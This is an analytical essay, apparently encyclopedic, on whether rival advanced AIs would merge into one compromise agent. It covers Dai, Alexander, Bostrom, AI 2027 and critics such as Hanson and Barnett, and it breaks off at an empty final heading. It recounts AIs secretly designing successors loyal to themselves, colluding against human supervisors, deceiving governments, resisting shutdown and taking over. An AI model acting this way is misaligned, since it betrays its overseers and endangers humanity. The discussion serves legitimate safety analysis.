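# Would Rival AIs Merge into One? Compromise Agents and the Place of Humans

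## What it would mean for rival AIs to merge

In writing about advanced AI, a merger is a deal in which two or more AIs with conflicting goals hand all their resources to one successor, called a compromise agent, and then shut down. The successor pursues a compromise between their goals that they agreed on beforehand. The idea goes back at least to 2008, and the people who take it seriously are mostly thinking of AIs far more capable than humans, each strong enough to inflict heavy losses on another in a fight.

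If merging were easy and safe for rival AIs, a world with many powerful AIs could come under the rule of a single agent without a war. That would end the balance people often picture, in which the rivals check one another and leave some room for humans. Writers disagree about how likely this is, and they rely mostly on arguments, game theory and invented scenarios because nobody has yet seen two rival AIs merge in this sense.

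### Utility, expected utility and Pareto optimality

The arguments use three ideas from decision theory and economics. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For example, an imaginary AI called the Astronomer cares only about how many telescopes exist. Its utility function assigns 10 to a world with ten telescopes and 4 to a world with four, whatever else those worlds contain.

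Expected utility extends the ranking to gambles by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. A coin flip between fourteen telescopes and none has an expected utility of 7, so the Astronomer would rather have ten for certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of how to choose well given one's aims is that a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Critics of the theory point to infinite values, goods that nobody can compare, imprecise probabilities and ordinary aversion to risk.

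An outcome is Pareto optimal when no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. If the Astronomer has a warehouse of seeds it will never use, and a neighbour wants to plant them, leaving the seeds there is not Pareto optimal.

A companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two uses of expected utility theory: to explain how people should decide and to explain how they do decide. Arguments about mergers need something like the second use, because they predict what AIs will do. Those predictions fail if real AIs turn out to have no tidy utility function to combine.

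### Fight, divide, trade or merge

The Astronomer has a rival, the Forester, whose utility is the number of square miles of forest. A desert and a river valley lie between them. The desert has room for 10 telescopes or 2 square miles of forest, and the valley has room for 4 telescopes or 10 square miles. Either AI can also use part of a site for a proportional result.

They could fight. Suppose the odds are even, the war ruins 40 percent of each site, and the winner takes what remains. If the Astronomer wins, it has room for 8.4 telescopes, so its expected utility before the war is 4.2. The Forester's is 3.6.

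They could instead split each site in half. That yields 7 telescopes and 6 square miles of forest, which both would prefer to war. But they would need a way to enforce the division. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from a forecasting group, three AIs agree to split outer space 50, 25 and 25 percent, and they jointly design a fourth AI to enforce the agreement. The three have not merged by building this shared enforcer, because they keep their own goals.

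The even split also wastes land, because the Forester has little use for its half of the desert and the Astronomer has little use for its half of the valley. If they trade those halves, they end up with 10 telescopes and 10 square miles of forest. This outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no rearrangement can add forest without removing telescopes.

Or they could merge. They build a successor and give it a weighted sum of their two utility functions:

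*U = a × (telescopes) + b × (square miles of forest)*

With equal weights, the successor fills the desert with telescopes, because 10 is more than 2, and the valley with trees, because 10 is more than 4. The trade had the same result. So if trading is frictionless, merging gives these two AIs nothing that a good trade would not.

But the outcome depends heavily on the weights. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, telescopes in the valley score 12 and forest scores 10, so the successor builds telescopes everywhere. The Forester gets no forest, which is worse than its prospects in the war, and an AI that could foresee this would refuse the deal.

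### Dai's comparison with companies

If merging has an advantage over trade, it must come from costs that the example left out. In *trade or merge?*, the programmer Wei Dai (2008) looked for these costs in the theory of the firm, starting with two human companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but increases agency costs, which are the costs of getting the people who work for you to act in your interest. A manager may prefer a bigger department to a more profitable one, for example, and the owners have to pay for audits, bonuses and supervision for as long as the firm exists.

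Two AIs face the same choice, but Dai thought that merging might be much more attractive for them. They would create a third AI that tries to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI would have no private ambitions that needed supervision. The original AIs would only have to verify, while building it, that it will pursue the agreed function, and Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. This procedure later became known as secure joint construction. The parties build the successor together, so that each can check it before handing anything over.

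Dai concluded from this that any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into one, simply to get the most out of cooperation.

A merger removes only some of the difficulties of trading. The information problem mostly disappears afterwards, since one mind now holds what both parents knew, but before the merger each parent still has reasons to bluff. Inspection replaces enforcement, and a single bargain over the weights replaces bargaining over many deals. A party can lose everything in that bargain, as the Forester found. Companies that regret a merger can sack the board or split up again, whereas AIs that have shut down and given away their assets can do neither. The merger avoids a stream of small difficulties by staking everything on one negotiation and one inspection. That could still be an excellent deal, but it depends on how reliable the inspection is, and the company comparison can't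 settle that.

Dai saw another weakness in the argument, which seems to assume that an intelligence is simply a process for maximizing something, a view he had argued against. He replied that an advanced mind might first deal with the goals that can't be described as maximizing something, such as answering philosophical questions, and that its work on the remaining goals would then look like maximizing. This conjecture is fairly optimistic, since it supposes that the mind finishes answering the philosophical questions.

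Dai also thought that AIs could merge without building a single new machine. Minds that can't physically combine but can rewrite themselves could all adopt the same combined utility function and remain separate. They would need some way to verify and enforce the change, perhaps a trusted third party. He noticed that this version might stall when only two such groups remained, because no outsider would be left to serve as the third party.

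Eleven years later Dai returned to the subject of companies in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), where he asked why firms stop growing, given the savings that size brings. His answer was that the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. If every worker were instead an AI loyal to the chief executive, most of the cost that comes from workers wanting different things would vanish, and the firm could keep growing. This doesn't require anyone to combine utility functions, or even to have one. It is therefore an alternative to merging as an explanation of how the world might end up with one agent in charge. Copies of a single AI could spread through the economy, and the other AIs' goals would have no effect on the result.

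### A short history

Dai posted the 2008 argument to SL4, a mailing list on the far future of AI, and found a problem with it within two months. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes cases in which two rational AIs would both refuse a successor that maximizes a simple weighted sum, but could agree on one that is irrational under standard decision theory.

He took the subject to LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, in a post called "An Alternative Approach to AI Cooperation", which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 31 July 2009. He offered the secure merger mainly as a way for AIs to enforce agreements without a court, and treated how they would reach an agreement as a separate problem. The two problems have stayed separate, and much of the later debate is about one or the other.

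The blogger Scott Alexander brought the idea to a wider public with his essay "The Hour I First Believed", published on April Fools' Day 2018. A passage quoted in LessWrong's entry on "values handshakes" describes two superintelligences that merge instead of going to war, with each side's values counting in proportion to its strength, so that 60-40 odds of victory give a 60-40 mix of goals. The full essay is much stranger, combining the handshake with trade between universes that can't affect one another. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a set of reader's notes, suggests that the date provides plausible deniability. The notes also question the essay's assumption that each universe ends up under one superintelligence, because several competing AIs might share it with none in full control. Two superintelligences might also agree to a values handshake only with each other.

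In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai (2019) considered what it would mean for humans if AIs could merge. He doubted that such AIs would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and so doubted that humans could rely on those laws for protection. He also worried that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could not merge with one that doesn't.

By 2025 the idea had appeared in forecasting. In the race ending of AI 2027, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, one jointly designed successor replaces an American and a Chinese AI. The idea's history is still short. One author wrote most of the early texts, and the later ones are mostly variations on his, so the number of people repeating the idea is weak evidence that it is right.

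### Bostrom's singleton

Dai wrote that AIs might merge into a "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

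Bostrom's concept of a singleton covers more than one giant mind. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Even a self-enforcing moral code could qualify, provided it spread everywhere and coordinated behaviour closely enough. A singleton may contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. For Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

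A merger need not produce a singleton, because a strong rival may remain outside it, and a singleton can form without a merger. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that stays almost invisible and merely enforces a few background conditions, such as security. If several AIs kept their separate goals but lived under an enforcer that none of them could resist, the world would have a singleton in his sense but no compromise agent. A plural order, in which several AIs, or AIs and humans, hold independent power, requires not only a variety of goals but also someone other than the top agency who can refuse its demands.

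Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He based this on the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies, and on technologies such as better surveillance. He didn't base the forecast on AIs merging, so it gives little reason to expect them to merge.

### Other things called merging

Engineers use "model merging" to mean something else. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as combining the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) of several neural networks into a single network that inherits their abilities. That network can then do the work of several while using only the computing resources of one. The simplest method is to average the parameters.

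In *Towards Reversible Model Merging For Low-rank Weights* (2025), an engineer has several models, each trained further on its own task, and looks for the combination with the best average performance across all the tasks. Unlike rivals reaching a compromise, the models don't bargain, and none of them has to consent. The method also normally assumes that they all started as the same pretrained network, which rival AIs from different developers would not have done. This kind of merging shows that abilities can sometimes be pooled, but not whether two agents would accept a common goal or could trust each other to build it in.

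Merging AI companies is also different from merging their AIs. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, a company called NeuroMorph joins its competitor Elaris Labs. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40 percent of the combined firm, and Elaris's model becomes the only flagship. The owners compromise, but NeuroMorph's model is replaced as a flagship. In the same scenario, two AIs form an entity of several hundred thousand intertwined copies of both, which the scenario likens to a corporate merger. Yet each AI still claims its own share when space is divided up.

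## The view that rival AIs would merge into one agent

The case for merging starts from the premise that two very capable AIs would lose a lot by fighting. In a passage from Scott Alexander's essay reproduced on LessWrong, humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy have built one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. The two AIs meet midway. Neither can persuade the other because they share no values, and each wants everything the other has.

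Alexander gives four reasons for the two AIs to avoid a war. Either one might lose everything. Both would have to spend resources on weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be left so weak that a third party could destroy it. And a losing superintelligence might try to ruin the victory, perhaps by setting off vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which empty space decays and destroys the universe. Alexander adds that fighting might also be "redundant and kind of stupid", since two minds this good at prediction might both know beforehand who would win and how.

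His alternative is the values handshake. If both AIs accept that the paperclip AI has a 60 percent chance of winning, they can replace their own programming with that of a child superintelligence, designed together, that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. (Giving the two utility functions weights of 60 and 40 would not generally produce that mix, but this is a difficulty about how to write the child's goal, and the reasons for wanting a child survive it.)

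The AIs in this scenario don't mind being replaced. A human founder might block a merger that would end her job, let alone her life. The paperclip AI has no such reason to object, since it wants paperclips to exist and doesn't care who makes them. An AI that valued survival for its own sake would need much better terms to agree to merge.

### The gains in numbers

A small example shows which parts of the argument support merging and which support only peace. Suppose the two AIs are competing for 50 units of wire and 50 units of sheet metal. A unit of wire makes 2 clips or 1 tack, and a unit of sheet metal makes 1 clip or 2 tacks. An AI that used all the material could make either 150 clips or 150 tacks.

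If the two AIs fight, the war destroys 20 percent of everything, and the winner has enough left to make 120 clips or tacks. The paperclip AI has a 60 percent chance of winning, so it can expect 72 clips, and the thumbtack AI can expect 48 tacks. If they divide each material 60-40, the paperclip AI gets 30 units of each and makes 90 clips, while the thumbtack AI gets 20 of each and makes 60 tacks. A merged agent could turn all the wire into clips and all the sheet metal into tacks.

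| Arrangement | Clips | Tacks |
|---|---|---|
| War (expected) | 72 | 48 |
| 60-40 split of each material | 90 | 60 |
| Joint use | 100 | 100 |

The split beats the war by 18 clips and 12 tacks, entirely because it avoids the destruction. A war that destroyed nothing would have the same expected value as the split, 90 clips and 60 tacks. The risk of losing everything, which is on Alexander's list, has no separate effect here because an AI that values every clip equally is indifferent between 90 clips for certain and a 60 percent chance of 150. The risk would matter to an AI that cared more about its first clips than its last.

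Adding a 10 percent chance that the war destroys everything has a larger effect, lowering the expected results to about 65 clips and 43 tacks.

All four problems are reasons to make some kind of deal, but a peace treaty would avoid them as well as a merger would. Alexander sees this and offers two reasons to prefer a merger to splitting the universe. The merged agent can put each resource to its best use without trading, and it can present a completely united front to any third party that threatens it.

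In the example, the first of these reasons amounts to a gain of 10 clips and 40 tacks. But frictionless trade produces the same gain, as it did for the Astronomer and the Forester. Starting from the 60-40 split, the paperclip AI can trade its 30 units of sheet metal for the thumbtack AI's 20 units of wire, and the two will then make 100 clips and 100 tacks.

A merger might still save enough in transaction costs to matter. The paperclip AI gains only 10 clips from the swap, so if haggling, shipping and guarding against fraud would use up more than that, it will refuse, and the thumbtack AI will miss out on 40 tacks. The paperclip AI might also hold out for better terms. Swapping 20 units for 20 would leave 110 clips and 80 tacks, which also wastes nothing, so the two AIs could argue over the terms for a long time. They could have the same argument over a merged successor's goal, but they would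 only have to settle it once.

Merging also gives the two AIs a united front against a third. An alliance can fight together too, but the third AI can break it up by offering one member a separate peace, such as 110 tacks if the thumbtack AI stands aside. A merged agent can't be split this way, because neither original AI still exists to accept the offer. This advantage doesn't depend on how many resources trade uses up, but it does require a threatening third party.

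Merging might also help the AIs keep the peace. Suppose they accept the 60-40 odds and draw lots for the whole stock instead of fighting. If the paperclip AI loses the draw, it still has its army and a 60 percent chance of winning a war, so it may attack. A thumbtack AI that honours its own losses would then have to win both the draw and the war, which cuts its chance of ending up in control from 40 percent to 16. Agreeing on the odds therefore isn't enough for peace, because the parties also need a deal that holds afterwards. Once a merger is complete, no party with its own goal and its own army remains to break it. But Alexander offers the option only to superintelligences "that trusted each other", which assumes away most of the difficulty of making a merger binding.

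### From two AIs to a whole society

Dai's 2008 argument extends from pairs of AIs to whole societies of them merging into one. In a note for "nit-picking decision theorists", he added that the merged agent would combine the AIs' priors (the probabilities each started from before it saw any evidence) as well as their utility functions.

Merging becomes more attractive as the number of AIs grows, because there are more relationships to police. Two AIs form one pair, while ten form 45, and any pair might cheat or fall out. An AI that stays outside a merger also still needs contracts with the others and defences against them. Dai said only that a single agent "may be" the result, and the argument identifies a pressure to merge but not its strength.

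The argument's strength depends on what makes cooperation difficult. In a 2019 exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, Dai said that most coordination problems seemed to come from differences in values. Hanson had written that even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate poorly. If Dai is right, giving everyone a single goal removes most of the problem. On Hanson's view, though, a successor running on millions of machines would still have trouble coordinating its own parts, which would reduce the benefit of merging.

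### AIs that have no utility function

Alexander's and Dai's mergers both combine two sets of values in fixed proportions, which is easiest to imagine when each AI has its values written down. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a question posted to LessWrong in 2023, objects that AIs look increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions, so telling them to merge their utility functions is about as helpful as telling humans to do it. The post also compares AIs reading each other's source code to humans trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans.

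Dai answered that AIs which repeatedly improve themselves would probably end up with a utility function, or some other stable and explicit record of their values, because this would protect them from manipulation and from gradual changes in what they want. It would also make them easier to cooperate with. But he thought AIs could merge even without utility functions, by negotiating and jointly building successors whose values were a compromise between their own. He expected this to take them much less effort and fewer resources than anything comparable takes humans.

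The closest human equivalent he could think of was having and raising children together, though the two aren't very similar. As Dai had pointed out in 2019, parents usually hand over their resources as late as they can, while the AIs in his scheme would do so as soon as possible.

He had also sketched how a merger might work for neural networks, whose values nobody has written down. The AIs would find the part of each network that encodes its values, then build a successor that optimizes a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. They wouldn't need to translate either part into a formula, although they would probably have to examine both to set the weights. This assumes that a network's values can be separated from the rest of it. Dai replied that some AIs with separable values would be nearly as intelligent as those without, and would outcompete the others because they could merge.

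AIs could still merge by negotiating a successor as a fallback, but an observer couldn't work out what a successor with a negotiated bundle of values would do. Neither could the parents, unless they understood their own values fairly well. The case of the clips and tacks is predictable because it has two utility functions and a fixed set of weights. A related point led Dai to the uncomfortable conclusion that AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximizers, would have an advantage both in making their values explicit and in merging.

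### Would competition favour AIs that can merge?

Dai's reply about separable values is a special case of a broader argument that he made to Hanson in 2019 without mentioning utility functions. Biological evolution has tried only a small part of the range of possible minds. AI designers, or competition among AIs, will eventually be able to search much more of it. That larger range must include minds far better at coordination than humans. Since coordinating well is a large competitive advantage, designers and competition will both select for it.

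Dai allowed that this could fail if the winning designs had to give up some ability to coordinate in exchange for something more valuable. He didn't expect such a tradeoff without a specific reason, and he thought it would become less likely as the search went on.

One objection in the same discussion, from evolutionary biology, was that cooperative organisms don't always win, because a cheat can enjoy the benefits of cooperation without contributing, and its genes then spread. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with a mechanism to ensure that it is mutual, as in a merger where both sides inspect the successor. That deals with cheats if the mechanism works, but the selection argument then assumes that it works and can't be evidence that it will.

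A company that builds AIs will want them to work well with their own copies, its staff and its customers. It has little reason to want an AI that would compromise the company's aims with a competitor's, and good reason to train that tendency out. The argument from selection is therefore much stronger if AIs design their own successors than if companies still choose what to build. Even then, competition might reward AIs that write excellent contracts or build a shared enforcer rather than merge. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai claimed that AIs will coordinate more easily and on a greater scale than humans can, and offered merging as an example of how they might do it.

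### The promise of a later merger

A merger could affect what AIs do long before it happens. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* considers a plan to control several superintelligent AIs by playing them off against one another. Because their goals conflict, one might hope that each AI would report the others' plots to its human supervisors.

The essay replies that superintelligences would work out how to specify their own values exactly, even if those values started as unreadable arrays of numbers. They could then create a successor whose values were a weighted sum of theirs, give it all their resources and let it keep the peace. They couldn't do this while humans were watching, but each would know that they could do it once the humans were out of the way. Each could therefore join a conspiracy without expecting the others to take everything at the end.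 On this account, the AIs would need to trust one another only until they could build the successor.

The essay concedes in a footnote that building the merged agent might be hard, since every AI would have a chance to sabotage the work in its own favour. But it argues that humans sometimes manage comparable projects, such as international treaties, and that cryptography might let the AIs approve the successor only if it has the advertised values. The comparison with treaties is weaker than it looks, because a country that discovers cheating can leave a treaty and rearm. The essay calls the argument from merging plausible but unnecessary, and bases its main case on the claim that the powerful can negotiate with one another faster and more often than the weak can.

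### The 2029 deal in AI 2027

In the best-known recent picture of a merger, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the conspiracy also comes first and the successor later. The scenario imagines a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. It has two endings, and the merger happens in the one where the race continues.

OpenBrain's system Agent-4 develops goals that conflict with those of its makers. It secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. By 2028 Agent-5 controls OpenBrain's computers almost completely and advises much of the American government. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is less capable, but it understands what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same if it had the chance. The two systems have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other's interests against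 the humans.

Each country's AIs then persuade their government that the other country is building terrifying weapons. To keep up, both governments hand over factories and military systems to their AIs. By 2029 both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, along with new missiles and missile defences.

The diplomats then secure an agreement between America and China to stop the arms race and use AI for everyone's benefit. Its central term, proposed by the AIs themselves, is that a single successor, Consensus-1, will replace both countries' AIs. The two governments present it to the public as an AI programmed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two superintelligences design it and its hardware together, under the slogan "trust, but verify". International monitors watch as America ceremoniously replaces every chip that runs Agent-5, and China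 goes through a similar procedure.

The AIs do compromise, but only with each other, because they would rather avoid a war. Consensus-1 takes its warped goals from both of its predecessors. On the American side, those goals go back to Agent-4, whose goals the scenario describes as a messy collection that roughly amounts to doing impressive research, gaining knowledge and resources, and protecting and increasing the power of its own collective. The honesty and harmlessness that OpenBrain tried to teach Agent-4 were only means to those ends. Nothing is left that could oppose Consensus-1, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

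The story gives almost no detail about the goals the merged AI inherits from the Chinese AI. A footnote explains that these goals are represented too, and may be different, but that the story omits the details because they didn't seem important. Those details matter to anyone interested in mergers. The story also doesn't give the weight each AI's goals received or explain how the two AIs settled on it. The AIs cooperate for about a year before they merge, so in the story, rivals with separate goals can keep a secret agreement for that long. The only reason it gives for merging is that they didn't want to have to fight.

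### How the replacement is supposed to work

According to an appendix on coordination technology, anyone who learned to control AIs much smarter than themselves would also gain a new way to make treaties. Two parties could design a superintelligence that carries out a compromise between their interests, or one that must always obey an agreed treaty, and let it replace both originals.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the design step as impossible today but easy once somebody has solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend. They argue that if an AI can be aligned to a company's specification, it can also be aligned to a treaty. This approach would suit AIs without utility functions, since the parties would have to agree on a text rather than a formula for everything they value.

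They expect the replacement step to be harder, because each side must check that the other is going through with it. They propose replacing the old AIs gradually on both sides. A side that backs out when the process is 30 percent complete would have to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its adversary's. If the two sides began with 100 units of computing power each, the defector would have 70 against 130. If it backed out at the halfway point, it would have 50 against 150.

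The argument is less secure when the sides are unequal, but it still holds. If they start at 60 and 40, the stronger one keeps the larger force until a sixth of its machines have changed over, when both forces stand at 50. It could still win a war before then, but it could have won more easily before the process started. So if it preferred the deal at the start, the first few replacements give it no new reason to attack.

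Either side could also hide some data centres that still run its old AI. The appendix says that once most of a country's machines run the new system, the treaty binds those machines to find and expose the hidden ones, which makes cheating, openly or in secret, extremely risky. It also says that this removes the need for trust or goodwill. If that is right, it fills the largest gap in Alexander's essay, where the superintelligences had to trust each other from the start.

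But this mechanism protects the parties only from each other's old machines, and it depends on the new AI being what both sides believe it is. If one side has hidden a loyalty to itself in the design, each replaced chip makes that side stronger, and the gradual schedule helps it win. The humans in the scenario have the same problem. They monitor the replacement of the chips, which goes as agreed, but they have misunderstood what the new chips run.

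### How much weight the scenario can bear

AI 2027 shows that a merger can fit into a detailed story without an obvious contradiction. This is useful because writing the story meant facing questions about hidden data centres and half-finished replacements that a short essay can leave out. But a scenario is not evidence that its events will happen, so AI 2027 doesn't show that AIs would choose to merge. It also isn't a second, independent opinion in favour of the values handshake, since Alexander contributed to both.

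The authors warn in the introduction that much of the scenario is guesswork. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and threw out many drafts. In another appendix, they compare predicting the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They chose to be concrete anyway, and say they aren't particularly attached to this version of events. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project published a grading of the scenario's predictions for 2025, but the accuracy of those predictions is very weak evidence about a bargain between superintelligences in 2029.

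The AI Futures Project's January 2026 scenario better shows how much the merger depends on the story's other assumptions. The group changed two main ones, so that several American companies now compete closely and Agent-4 resists when its makers try to shut it down. Agent-4 and a Chinese AI again join forces, but Consensus-1 does not replace them, and the story ends with the three-way division of space under a shared enforcer.

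## The view that AIs would stay separate

In that ending, each of the three AIs keeps its own goals and its own share of space, and several writers expect real AIs to do something similar. Such an arrangement can last only if no AI overpowers the rest and the AIs don't merge. Most arguments that it would last rule out only one of these outcomes, so a good argument against conquest may not apply to mergers.

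### Software that can copy itself

In 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave Dai several reasons to doubt that AIs would merge. The first was that an AI's utility function might be hard to separate from the rest of its neural network. Dai replied that AIs with separable values would outcompete the others because they could merge.

That reply assumes that AIs with separable values can find one another. An AI gains nothing from being able to merge unless it meets another that can too. If a few mergeable AIs appear among many with tangled values, competition won't favour them for this ability. They would first have to become common for some other reason, perhaps because developers wanted AIs whose goals they could inspect.

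Ngo also thought that AIs might find it harder than humans to keep agreements. Code that can copy itself anywhere in the world might break an agreement and disappear, whereas a person's body makes it difficult to hide from a government or stay anonymous.

Suppose the Astronomer promises the Forester to stay out of the river valley, secretly leaves a copy of itself on machines the Forester doesn't know about, and then breaks the promise. The Forester can shut down every computer it knows of, but the copy keeps running, and the Astronomer doesn't care which copy builds the telescopes. Threatening to destroy the Astronomer therefore does little to deter it. Threatening its telescopes still works, because an AI that wants large physical things needs mines and factories, which are hard to hide.

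Dai answered Ngo by pointing to his argument about the wide range of possible minds, which doesn't deal with copying. A better answer is that copying threatens contracts more than mergers, because the parties must keep to a contract for years but only have to hand over their resources once to merge. A hidden copy could survive the handover, but it would own only what it had hidden. So if Ngo is right about runaway software, AIs that can check the handover have one more reason to merge instead of trading.

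His last reason is harder to reverse. AIs could have a much wider range of goals and ways of thinking than humans have, so they might be less predictable to one another and have less in common. Dai's argument from the range of possible minds counts against his own position here, because a range that includes superb coordinators also includes minds that cannot understand each other. Another participant in the discussion added that AIs may not share humans' bias towards trusting people. They might judge each other's trustworthiness very accurately and conclude that they should rarely cooperate.

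Another objection was that a superintelligence would be superhuman at cheating as well as at cooperating. Dai agreed that it would be much better than a human at cheating humans. But he saw no reason why it should be better at cheating another superintelligence than humans are at cheating each other, since the other superintelligence would also be superhuman at catching cheats. This is a fair reply to the claim that AIs will trust each other less than humans do, but it doesn't show that they will trust each other more. If cheating and detection improve together, two AIs could trust each other about as much as two humans can now, and very few humans would give everything they own to a new agent they had designed together.

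### Would anyone notice in time?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than humans, but he denies that this follows automatically from intelligence or will happen all at once. He thinks the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree, and that humans will hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating. Flawless coordination would be a problem for humanity's smarter successors to deal with. Meanwhile, law and trade would keep working, because even a very powerful agent usually does better inside a legal system than at war with everyone else.

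A critic replied that a gradual increase can still end with the AIs acting as one agent. Barnett answered that people would then see power concentrating step by step, notice the harms before they became extreme, and be able to pull back if the downsides were too great.

But steady improvement in coordination doesn't guarantee that power will concentrate gradually. Suppose that merging is worth 10 units to a pair of AIs, and that negotiating and inspecting the successor costs 15 units at first and one unit less each year. No pair merges until the sixth year, when the cost falls to 9 and every pair in the same position has a reason to merge. Barnett has a partial answer, since he expects AIs to differ in how well they coordinate. Some pairs would then merge years before others, and people could treat the early mergers as a warning.

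Someone must also be able to act on the warning. If humans hand over control while AI coordination is still mediocre, as Barnett expects, the only agents able to stop later mergers will be AIs, possibly the same ones that want to merge. A healthy legal system would not necessarily keep the AIs apart either, since they could merge into a single agent through a series of lawful contracts. Human companies often merge legally, and a government that wants to keep them separate needs laws against particular mergers and the power to enforce them.

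Barnett had reached a similar view from history in 2019. When forecasting, he starts by assuming that AI won't change long-term trends, then adjusts for the evidence. Most technologies haven't disrupted the centuries-old trends in how people resolve conflicts, and he thought cooperation had been increasing gradually for a few hundred years, so he expected that increase to continue. Bostrom saw a similar trend but forecast a singleton. The trend may well continue smoothly, as Barnett expects, but we can't infer from that where it will stop.

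The critic also objected to leaving the problem to smarter successors. There might be no solution once AIs are in control, in which case the only safe course would be to keep humans in charge until they find a better one. Barnett replied that if a problem is neither imminent nor clearly inevitable, becoming more intelligent is usually a better way to solve it than stopping to think. He added that a worldwide pause on AI would need vast central controls, which makes it a strange remedy for people who fear a single agent ruling the world.

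They also disagreed about time. Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 percent, and the critic asked whether he meant calendar years or years as the AIs experience them. The distinction matters a lot for an argument based on gradual change, because if AIs think a hundred times faster than people, a decade of careful negotiation for them would take about five calendar weeks.

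Barnett also raised the evolutionary objection about cheats. Dai's answer, a mechanism that makes cooperation mutual, covers an AI that cheats on the terms of a merger but not one that never joins. If two of three AIs merge and stop fighting each other, the third may benefit from the peace while keeping its own goals, so each AI would prefer that the other two merge first. The merged agent could try to withhold the benefits of the merger, but it couldn't easily exclude the third AI from the peace.

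### Agreeing on the goal and still getting in each other's way

Hanson told Dai that it seemed implausible on its face that AIs would be vastly better at coordinating. He had already argued that shared values aren't enough for coordination. For example, two ambulance crews with exactly the same wish to save lives may still both drive to one accident while nobody goes to another.

Dai asked what other obstacles there were, and Barnett later named some. People who want the same thing usually also need to know that they do, know that everyone else knows it, be sure that the others are willing to cooperate, and understand what they would gain. A radio would solve most of this for the ambulance crews. AIs that can send each other large amounts of information should have even less trouble, so Barnett's list supports Hanson's view less than it first seems to.

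Dai supported his view by returning to the troubles of large companies, which he blamed on the lack of an enforceable deal for everybody to stop shirking and infighting. Similarly, an academic institution can easily enforce an agreement to reward published papers, but not one to reward work on the most important problems. These are good examples of people wanting different things. Red tape, which he also mentioned, is a less clear example. Some of it exists to stop employees cheating, but some exists because head office doesn't know what the branches are doing, and it would need reports even if every employee wanted what was best for the company.

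Another participant argued that an efficient outcome, in the economist's sense, already corresponds to some compromise between everyone's aims. People fall short of it because of transaction costs such as missing information. Two AIs therefore can't remove every such cost by writing down the compromise and giving it to a successor, because the successor still has to find out where the wire and the sheet metal are.

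History also offers some support for Hanson's view. A commenter in the 2019 discussion compared AIs with groups that were better organized than their neighbours. Farming societies could raise armies that amazed hunter-gatherers, and European powers divided up other continents while constantly fighting one another. Each group coordinated well enough to defeat less organized people, but none achieved peace within its own ranks. The commenter suggested that better-organized groups face harder coordination problems because their world is larger and more complicated. If that is right, AIs could be far better at cooperating than humans and still remain rivals for a very long time. The analogy is limited because AIs might be able to build a successor together, inspect it and hand over their power to it, which European kings could not do.

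In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) expected many competing suppliers to sell AI systems of similar ability at similar prices. The systems would improve gradually and be about as specialized as human workers are now. If a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the company would quickly notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but Hanson pointed out that the world has long experience with disobedient managers and generals.

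In that world, competition limits the harm any one party can do. Rival armies hold each other back, and employees can leave a bad employer. Hanson thought AI would worsen these harms only if it made such competition much less effective. He mentioned a claim, which he attributed to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that all highly capable AIs would naturally merge into a single system and defeat these checks. Hanson called this quite implausible and returned to arguing that AI progress is unlikely to come in sudden leaps.

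Hanson's detailed case against leaps, drawn from the history of innovation, doesn't count against mergers, because twenty AIs that improved slowly and side by side could still decide to become one. His picture of specialized systems is more relevant, since a program that only schedules taxis has no wider goal to put into a compromise. But that protects the world only as long as firms keep buying specialized systems. Hanson also observed that the machine learning systems of the time seemed close to each other in ability and not remotely inclined to mount a coup, which is weak evidence about the much more capable agents that came later.

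### When could one AI outrun the rest?

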